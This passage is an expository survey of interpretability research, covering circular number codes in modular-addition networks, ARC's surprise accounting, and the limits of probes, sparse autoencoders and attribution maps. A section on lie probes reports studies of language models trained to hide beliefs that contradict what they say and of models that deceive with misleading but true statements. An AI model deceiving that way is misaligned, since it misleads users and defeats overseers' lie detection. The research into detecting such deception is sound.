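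If the numbers 0 to 11 sit 30° apart on a circle, with *t* at angle 30*t*°, then adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the same direction, so the resulting position is the remainder after dividing the sum by 12. For example, 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. Their angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

A network has no angles, only lists of numbers, so it needs coordinates. The point for 10 is (cos 300°, sin 300°) = (0.5, −0.87), and the point for 3 is (0, 1). The standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum give

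cos 390° = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87,
sin 390° = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5,

and (0.87, 0.5) is the point for 1. To choose an answer, the network can give each candidate *c* the score cos(30° × (10 + 3 − *c*)). This is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 0 and 2, and −1 for 7 on the opposite side.

Networks learn this code without being given it. Researchers typically train a network on pairs of numbers, treating each number as an arbitrary symbol with its own learned vector, called an embedding. Plotted in the right plane, the embeddings form a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies that report such a structure. The numbers need not be in counting order around the circle. A network may place successive numbers 150° apart instead of 30°, and the addition works just as well. The code's frequency is the number of full turns it makes as *t* runs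 through all its values, and networks usually use several frequencies at once.

### Clocks and pizzas

Neel Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered a network that appeared to add angles as above. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this the clock algorithm and described another way to use the same circle. The clock algorithm requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, as in the formulas for the cosine and sine. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can do this with its attention mechanism, which lets the content of one position control how much another contributes. Without adjustable attention, a network can easily average the coordinates but has difficulty multiplying them.

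The pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers on the clock face. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies on the line through the centre at 15°. Every pair that adds up to 1 on the clock has its midpoint on this line. Pairs that add up to 2 have theirs on the line at 30°, and so on, and these lines cut the disc into slices. The network only has to work out which slice the midpoint is in, ignoring which side of the centre it is on. Ordinary networks can do this with their simple non-linear functions.

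The drawback is that some midpoints fall close to the centre, where all slices meet. In the pizza algorithm the score for candidate *c* on a 12-hour clock is

|cos(15° × (*a* − *b*))| × cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*)),

and the clock's score lacks the first factor. So the two algorithms differ in how strongly they favour the right answer:

| Numbers | Right answer | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
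|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so the midpoint of each pair is the centre. A single pizza therefore gives the same result for both pairs, even though their sums are 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues used modulus 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, though some come close. They compared two networks with circular embeddings, one with constant attention and one with ordinary adjustable attention. In the constant-attention network, the score for the right answer depended on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. When the researchers kept only one of its circles, it still got 32.8% of sums right, and the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the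 clock formula. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, while the network with adjustable attention reached 100%.

Several circles help because each one works poorly for different pairs of numbers. Take two numbers that are 29 apart with modulus 59. At frequency 1 they are nearly opposite each other on the circle and the pizza's first factor is 0.03, but at frequency 2 they are close together and it is almost 1.

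Zhong and colleagues found six circles in the constant-attention network's embeddings, but the network relied mostly on three of them. Those three gave 99.7% accuracy on their own, and the other three only 16.7%. The researchers conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training to cover the blind spots and then lost their role. All six would appear in a plot of the embeddings, so a plot alone would not distinguish the features that explain the network's success from those that only accompany it.

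### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are versions of one procedure, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 11 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, it is 1, 4, 7 or 10. Of these, only 1 also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.

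A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, and the networks use a looser method. Neurons of a given frequency become active when the answer falls within a band of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. A single band contains many candidates, but neurons with other frequencies pick out other bands, and the right answer is where the bands overlap.

This account leads to a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if *m* frequencies are chosen at random for modulus *n*, then with probability at least ρ the right answer's score beats every wrong one by more than δ*m*, provided that

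*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for modulus 59, and nine are enough for modulus 5,900, which is a hundred times larger. In the experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

They also replaced the inputs to individual neurons with fitted sine waves and found that accuracy stayed high. One simple type of wave was enough for every layer of plain feedforward networks with up to four layers. In transformers, it was enough only for the first layer, and later layers needed a second type. They don't know why networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use every available frequency instead of just a few.

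Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock arises in practice. They grouped the neurons in Zhong and colleagues' published trained networks by frequency and looked at the inputs to each group. In both the supposed clock and pizza networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in a group, and the points filled a disc, as the midpoints of pairs of points on a circle would. A design that keeps the two input numbers in separate places instead of adding them gave a four-dimensional doughnut shape.

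This is good evidence that the two networks share a representation at that stage. The outputs still differ, as Zhong and colleagues measured, and people may reasonably disagree about whether that difference makes two algorithms or two versions of one. By the standard of proportionality, the answer depends on what we want to explain. The shared template explains why such different networks all get modular sums right. To predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, we need to know how strongly its scores depend on the gap between the inputs, which the template doesn't specify.

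### What the circle leaves out

"The network puts numbers on circles" is an incomplete explanation, because a network with perfect circles could still give wrong answers if its later weights did not fit them. It does explain a good deal, including how a network can get sums right that it never saw in training, and why its errors follow the distances between numbers on the circle.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23. They found that each neuron's input weights followed a cosine of a single frequency with a starting angle, or phase, φ. Its output weights followed a cosine of the same frequency with phase 2φ. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports similar single-frequency neurons with matching phases in a generalised form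 of the task.

A short calculation shows why the doubled phase matters. Suppose that a neuron squares its input, a simplification that He and colleagues also use in their theory. For frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/23. The neuron's input is cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ), and its contribution to the score for candidate *c* is

cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + 2 cos(*wc* + 2φ) + cos(*w*(*a* + *b* + *c*) + 4φ)].

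Only the term cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) in the square brackets is largest at the right answer. The other terms depend on the neuron's phase, and in a single neuron they can easily outweigh it. If many neurons share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle, those other terms cancel. He and colleagues describe this as a majority vote.

The vote is still imperfect, because on nearly every sum two wrong answers also score well. Adding all 11 frequencies with equal weight gives the right answer a score of 5.25 when the two inputs differ. The candidates 2*a* and 2*b* score about 2.4, and every other candidate scores −0.5. The network still gets the sum right because the right answer scores higher. He and colleagues call this summed score a flawed indicator function.

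These conditions are also sufficient in a more realistic setting. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves this for neurons with the common ReLU function, which passes positive inputs on and replaces negative ones with zero. If a network has single-frequency weights, random input phases and output phases equal to the sum of the input phases, the probability that its answer is correct approaches 1 as the network grows wider. So the circles account for the accuracy only when combined with matching phases and enough variety among the neurons.

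### What a short explanation buys

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proposed using proofs to measure how much an explanation like this contributes. They trained a small transformer to output the largest number in a list, then wrote formal proofs that its accuracy was at least a certain value. They could easily measure the accuracy directly, but they wanted to know how short a proof could be and how close its guarantee would come to the true accuracy.

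*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, describes two extremes among proofs about a network's accuracy. A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input. It gives the exact accuracy but is very long. If the inputs are lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, it requires 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. At the other extreme, a proof that accuracy is at least 0% takes one line. Proofs between these extremes save work by using facts about how the network operates. If an analyst has understood the network correctly, the proof can be shorter without its guarantee getting much weaker.

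The proof that the toy network is 100% accurate takes one line, because h1 equals A and the output is the sign of h1. The proof for the network that follows ink colour also uses the fact that B agrees with A on 90% of inputs. It guarantees 90% accuracy. A false explanation, such as "h2 decides the answer" for the original network, yields no valid proof.

A simple explanation can be hard to prove when it leaves out many small parts of a network. Suppose the toy output is the sign of h1 plus 0.06 times the sum of 30 other units, each +1 or −1. Together these units can contribute up to 1.8 against h1, enough to flip the output. A proof that uses no other information about them must allow for this on every input, so its guarantee falls from 100% to 0%. If the units vary independently, like coin tosses, they flip the output on only about 0.07% of inputs. ARC sees this as the basic problem with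 proofs for large networks, since a proof must cover every way the parts might interact, including ways that never occur.

ARC's alternative is the heuristic explanation, which assumes that there is no structure except where someone has pointed it out. Here it would estimate 99.93% accuracy, but that estimate could change drastically if someone points out more structure. For example, if all 30 units turn out to be copies of B, they always push in the same direction and outweigh h1, so the output follows B and accuracy is 90%. ARC's heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest number gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

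### Counting surprise

Proof length and the tightness of a guarantee are in different units, so it is hard to say how much of one is worth how much of the other. ARC proposes measuring both parts of an explanation in bits, using what it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation.

A good explanation has a low sum of two terms. The first is the number of things we have to accept without justification, such as the free choices in the explanation. The second is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the phenomenon would happen by chance if the explanation were all we knew.

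ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that receives eight yes-or-no inputs, so there are 256 possible inputs. Both halves of the circuit use the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines them. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE every time. With no explanation, each output is a coin toss, and 256 heads in a row have a surprise of 256 bits. The explanation then improves in stages:

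| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so noting that the final gate is OR takes one bit and saves about 150. At the 8 inputs to the first layer, one half of the circuit has a NOT gate exactly where the other lacks one, and at the 7 later positions the NOT gates in the two halves match. Pointing this out takes 15 bits and saves slightly more than 15. Finally, ARC notes that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. Since ARC built the circuit by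 generating a random top half and negating it, it has good reason to think that no better explanation exists.

The third row shows that a true and important observation can look almost worthless by itself. The pattern of NOT gates is essential to the final explanation, but noticing it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit at first. A researcher who accepted only observations that noticeably lowered the total right away might easily give up there.

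The same accounting applies to a circular code in modular addition. With modulus 59 there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums, and a random guess gives one of 59 answers, so getting every sum right has a surprise of about 20,500 bits. Naming a frequency takes only about 5 bits, since there are 29 to choose from. But "the embeddings lie on three circles" leaves nearly all of the 20,500 bits unexplained, because a network with those embeddings could still give wrong answers. To reduce the unexplained surprise, the explanation must also cover the phases and the output weights, and each regularity it assumes there makes it longer.

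### Whether every success has an explanation

All of this assumes that there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. This principle would support the assumption, and ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* tries to turn the principle into a precise conjecture.

The gates of a reversible circuit never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit here turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. The coincidence, *P*, is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambles its inputs at random, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of none is about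 e^(−1,024), or one in 10^445.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking procedure that takes a circuit and a string of advice about it, accepts every circuit with property *P* when given some suitable short advice, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. "Short" means that the advice's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice is meant to describe whatever structure is responsible for *P*.

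There are several reasons to doubt the conjecture. If 99% became 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false, so the remaining 1% matters a great deal. The conjecture also doesn't require the advice to describe structure, so it could be true for a reason unrelated to explanation. An earlier version, about circuits that always output 1, had this flaw, because a procedure could satisfy it without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. ARC accepts that a cleverer form of sampling might make the current version trivial too. It also suspects that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property *P* by pure chance.

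In 2025, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson suggested stating the conjecture for randomly initialised neural networks. The networks' outputs on different inputs must be nearly independent, since otherwise a striking pattern in them might be ordinary. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that very wide networks have this property exactly when the activation function is non-linear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU averages about 0.4, so it fails unless one subtracts that amount. The proposal brings the conjecture closer to the systems people want to explain, but does not yet give evidence for or against it.

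### Explanations that compete with sampling

ARC has since moved to a more practical goal. Its *Competing with sampling* states a "matching sampling principle" about estimating a network's average output. The obvious method is to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs and take the mean, which gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With 100 inputs, for example, the expected squared error is one hundredth of the variance. The principle is that every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size, that lets a "mechanistic" estimator match this error in about the same time.

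ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly it means that the estimator reasons from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs, and the estimator starts from a rough argument that its average output is 0. It then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would give an average of about 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. ARC accepts this odd result because it thinks that if the output really is always 1, there is a reason, and the explanation should include it. Sampling shows that a reason exists but doesn't identify it, and inferring accurate representation from a network's success has the same limit.

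An explanation could just be the network's average output. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, a context, and requires the same explanation to produce good estimates of the average output for randomly chosen contexts.

Some results support the principle. According to a later overview from ARC, its researchers have an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer network more efficiently than sampling does, on average over random weights. ARC has made much less progress on the structure that training creates, which an explanation of success needs to capture. The group writes in the same overview that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem about encoding structure. It also raises the possibility that somebody could scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that studying the finished network would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC's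 answer is to follow the training process and record structure as it forms.

ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations, which may be as large as the network. If ARC is right about what a full explanation of a trained network looks like, a single simple feature will usually be only a small part of it. The feature can still be useful, as in the circuit example, where one bit about the final gate removed more than half of the surprise.

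### Where simplicity stops deciding

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) gather criteria for good explanations, which they call explanatory virtues, from several traditions in the philosophy of science and apply them to mechanistic interpretability. To qualify, an explanation must give a causal story about real parts of the network and make predictions that could turn out false. Among those that qualify, they give most weight to simplicity, to success on data the analyst had not seen, and to being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch.

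An explanation is hard to vary if every small change makes it worse, counting both its accuracy and its complexity. In their formula, it is a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity.

The explanation "The output is the sign of h1, and h2 tracks the ink" fails this test for the original toy network's answers, because dropping the remark about h2 makes it shorter without making it less accurate. A complete record of the arithmetic the network does on each input is perfectly accurate, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not consider it a good explanation because it compresses nothing.

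The simplicity of an explanation can be measured by the number of things it mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. For modular addition, "the network has a table of all 3,481 sums" mentions one thing, while an account with circles, phases and a majority vote mentions many. But writing out the table takes about 20,500 bits. A short program that does modular addition can generate the table, so the table is simple again by the third measure.

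The choice of measure has practical effects. Researchers normally train sparse autoencoders to describe each activation with as few features as possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that minimising the number of bits in the description instead helped with several known problems, such as one feature needlessly splitting into many. They consider compact proofs promising because these measure accuracy and simplicity together, though nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models. They think how the field should define simplicity is still an open question.

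Even an agreed definition would not settle how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation, and people with different purposes may choose differently. It would also leave ties between equally minimal explanations, some of which contradict each other. In the toy network, for example, "the output follows A" and "the output follows B" are equally short and equally accurate on the 90% of inputs where A and B agree.

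## Evidence from reading features off activations

Recording the toy network's activations and checking which of the two properties they carry does not break that tie, because they carry both. This causes most of the problems with this kind of evidence.

### What a probe measures

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at one layer and labels each input for the property of interest. The researcher then fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed, and measures its accuracy on inputs that played no part in the fitting. The usual choice is a linear classifier such as logistic regression:

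P(property holds) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight for each of them, and *b* is a constant.

Suppose the probe's only input is h2. Trained on labels for B (green ink), it is right every time. Trained on labels for the right answer, its best fit is *w* = 2.2 and *b* = 0, which gives a 90% probability to "5 or more" whenever h2 is +1. This probe is right on 90% of held-out inputs, although the network's output depends only on h1. If somebody chose the ink at random, so that A and B became independent, the probe for B would still be perfect, but the probe for the right answer would be right only half the time. Because it would still give its answers 90% probability, its average loss would be 1.74 bits, worse than the 1 bit from always answering "50%".

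Analysts rarely know which unit to pick, so they normally give the probe a whole layer. A probe for A then puts its weight on h1, a probe for B puts its weight on h2, and both score 100%. The scores don't show that the output depends on only one of these units. Both properties pass the first of Harding's three tests, information, but the scores provide no evidence about the other two. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but that information doesn't help explain how people navigate with the map.

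### Whether the probe did the work

In a real network there is another reason to distrust a high score. Activations often retain nearly everything about the input, so a flexible classifier may work out the property for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which each word gets one of 45 labels such as noun or verb. For the control task they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them word by word. The correction is

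selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting that hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6% and the real-task score by only 0.1 points. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because a probe can more easily identify the word from the first layer.

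Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured effort as well as accuracy. Imagine two people who both have the activations, while only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the true label probability *p*, sending that label costs log₂(1/*p*) bits. The receiver doesn't have the probe, though, so its cost has to count too. One option is to send the probe's weights. Another, the online code, avoids this by sending the labels in blocks. The first *t*₁ labels go without any help, at log₂ *K* bits each if there are *K* possible labels. Both people then fit the same probe to those labels, use it to encode the next block, refit on the larger set, and carry on:

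code length = *t*₁ log₂ *K* + the sum of log₂(1/*p*) over all later labels.

If the activations carry a property plainly, a few examples are enough to pick it up, and the rest of the labels are cheap. Given h2, a thousand right answers from the toy task would cost about 470 bits plus a little for the early blocks. Given h1 they would cost almost nothing beyond those blocks. On ELMo, with a probe that had two hidden layers, the results were:

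| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels (kilobits) | Code, random labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the real labels took little more than half as many bits to encode. Code lengths also stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy varied.

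How powerful a reader to allow is partly a matter of choice, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build that choice into their definition. Let *V* be a set of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones, and let H_V(*Y* | *X*) be the lowest average loss that any of them can reach when predicting *Y* from *X*. The usable information is

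I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y* | ∅) − H_V(*Y* | *X*),

where ∅ means that the predictor sees nothing. If *V* contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. An encrypted message carries plenty of ordinary information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, but almost none that an ordinary reader can use. Decrypting it creates usable information, whereas processing can never add to the ordinary kind.

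The toy network has an example of this too. Together, h1 and h2 determine whether A and B agree, so the pair carries all 0.47 bits of information about it. A linear probe gets none of this information, because A and B agree when both units are +1 and when both are −1, and no weighted sum is high in both cases and low in between. A probe with one hidden layer would be enough to get all of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version of usable information, which is the information about *Y* that *Z* makes usable beyond what *W* already provides. For example, h2 adds nothing about A for someone who already has h1.

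These corrections show whether a probe's accuracy comes from the activations or from the probe itself. They don't help decide whether h2 detects green ink, because a probe can read B from h2 with a single weight, the code is as short as possible, and all the information is usable.

Selectivity is also a flawed measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads out properties by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels. Each word always has the same label, so activations that identify the word also encode its label, and a high control score partly reflects information already in the network.

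Researchers still use both corrections. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses a description-length probe. Some newer controls test for a specific accidental correlation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

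The scores there are AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing scores 0.5. Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers and averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Position therefore doesn't fully explain the scores, but a control like this can only rule out a correlation that someone has thought to test.

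### Properties the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, probed networks for properties that could not help with the task they were trained on. The networks had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the cases apart. When probed for tense on sentences in both tenses, one network trained on this data scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equally large set of mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

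Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, the tense score of a comparable network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, and whether the training data varied in tense again made little difference.

A made-up task removed even the natural link between tense and words. The network judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the experimenters inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained a "c", even though this was irrelevant to the task. Networks with fewer units carried less of this information. If that trend continues, large language models should carry a lot of information that they never use, though the 2020 experiments did not include any modern ones.

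Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. This holds for properties that a reasonable probe could have found, but an analyst who tried only linear probes on the toy network would wrongly conclude that nothing in it revealed whether A and B agree.

### Truth probes and negated sentences

The best-known failure involves probes for truth. If a language model's activations revealed whether it took a statement to be true, people could catch it saying things it "knew" to be false. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for this on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject, and the accuracy was impressive.

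In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes on three late layers of LLaMA 30b (33 billion parameters). They used the activations at the last word of each statement because such models process each word using only that word and the ones before it, so the whole statement is first available there. The probes again did well on new topics. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. About half of the negated statements were true.

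| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, topic absent from training | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, topic absent from training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after training on the plain versions and on negations from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Five of the six scores in the middle row are below chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, so these probes seem to have been partly sensitive to it, or to something that goes with it. The bottom row is probably more damaging, because those probes were trained on every underlying fact with its label, and on hundreds of labelled negations, yet they did only somewhat better than chance.

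Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably picked up some other feature that accompanies truth in simple positive sentences, though they don't know which one. More negations in the training data would probably give better probes, but they doubt that this solves the problem, since a classifier can always pick up a correlation that holds in the sentences it has seen so far. The original design tested the probes on new topics but never varied the grammar.

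### Probes for lying

Later work on lie detection, with better tests, has found a similar problem. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated four detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Cooney also built 13 "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known fault. These models held hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, which Cooney verified using their written-out reasoning. Both probes did much worse on these models, as did a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words. A judge that read the reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies). This somewhat overstates the judge's performance, because the checking process favoured beliefs that were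 visible in the reasoning.

One possible cause is the training labels. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains its lie probes on prompts that either ask for a truthful answer or instruct the model to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. Every lie in the training data therefore follows an instruction to lie, so a probe could score well by recognising the instruction. To guard against this, the study also scores each probe on up to three other kinds of lie.

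Even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that mislead without being false, as when a child who broke a vase says that the cat was on the shelf. In most examples people think to collect, falsehood and deception occur together, so an analyst can mistake a detector of falsehood for a detector of deception.

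### Sparse autoencoders as probes

All of these probes need labels, and a label may not match what the probe picks up. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the features first, so that they can be named afterwards. An encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many latents at once, so each input switches on only a few. People or other models then label a latent from the texts that activate it most.

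If sparse autoencoder latents match the concepts a model works with, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and cope better with unfamiliar inputs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 binary classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They selected the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, fitted a linear probe to them, and compared it with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations. They also measured whether adding autoencoder probes to the five methods improved results when the best method for each task was chosen on validation data. With plenty of data, an autoencoder probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes made results slightly worse on average. With scarce data or unbalanced classes, adding them brought no average gain. In direct comparisons, they did no better than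 logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse on inputs that differed from the training data.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, which fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase. It detected something real and relevant, but its label was too general.

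Another latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82 and responded mainly to full stops. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The autoencoder made this shortcut easy to see, but the researchers could also find it by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million words and word fragments and looking at where it responded most.

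An apparent advantage also shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues used stronger ordinary probes for comparison. Probes that combined latents from a whole text beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of a sample of 60 tasks when the ordinary probes used only the end of the text. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used the whole text. They don't treat this as a judgment on sparse autoencoders in general, and they point out that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

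### Importance maps and the size of a feature

Other common ways of reading a network have the same weakness. Attribution methods score each pixel of an image by its importance to the network's answer, and people use them to catch shortcuts. In a well-known case, the scores for a classifier that separated horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, which did appear mostly with one class.

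Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attribution maps would look different if a watermark in the pictures were irrelevant. They trained classifiers on three versions of a set of cat and dog pictures. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark; in the second, half of each did; in the third, none did. The classifiers trained on the first version used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it no longer went with the animal. They then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark.

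In all three groups, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method, while whether it had been informative or irrelevant during training explained 2% to 3%. Classifiers trained without any watermarks gave it the most importance, and a simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the classifier at all, produced similar maps. When the researchers reversed the brightness scale so that dark pixels had high values, without changing how the pictures looked, two of the methods gave the watermark less importance than before.

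The small difference in the expected direction was statistically reliable, so the maps do reflect, at least slightly, what the classifier learned. But the horse example would probably have looked much the same if the watermark had been harmless. Clark and colleagues tested one kind of network on two sets of manipulated pictures, and other attribution methods may do better.

A feature can account for much of the variation in a network's activations without mattering more to its task. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two features of a list of 32 yes-or-no inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. Each feature had its own output, so neither was more important, and the networks reported both perfectly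 on new lists. Yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

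Suppose that h1 in the toy network were ±0.1 instead of ±1. The output is the sign of h1, so it would not change. But h2 would now account for 99% of the variation in the activations, and a plot of them would show mainly ink colour. This bias doesn't always favour the easy feature, so there is no simple correction for it. In one experiment, ResNets, a family of image networks, learned shape more slowly than colour, yet shape accounted for more of the variation in their activations.

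### Descriptions in words

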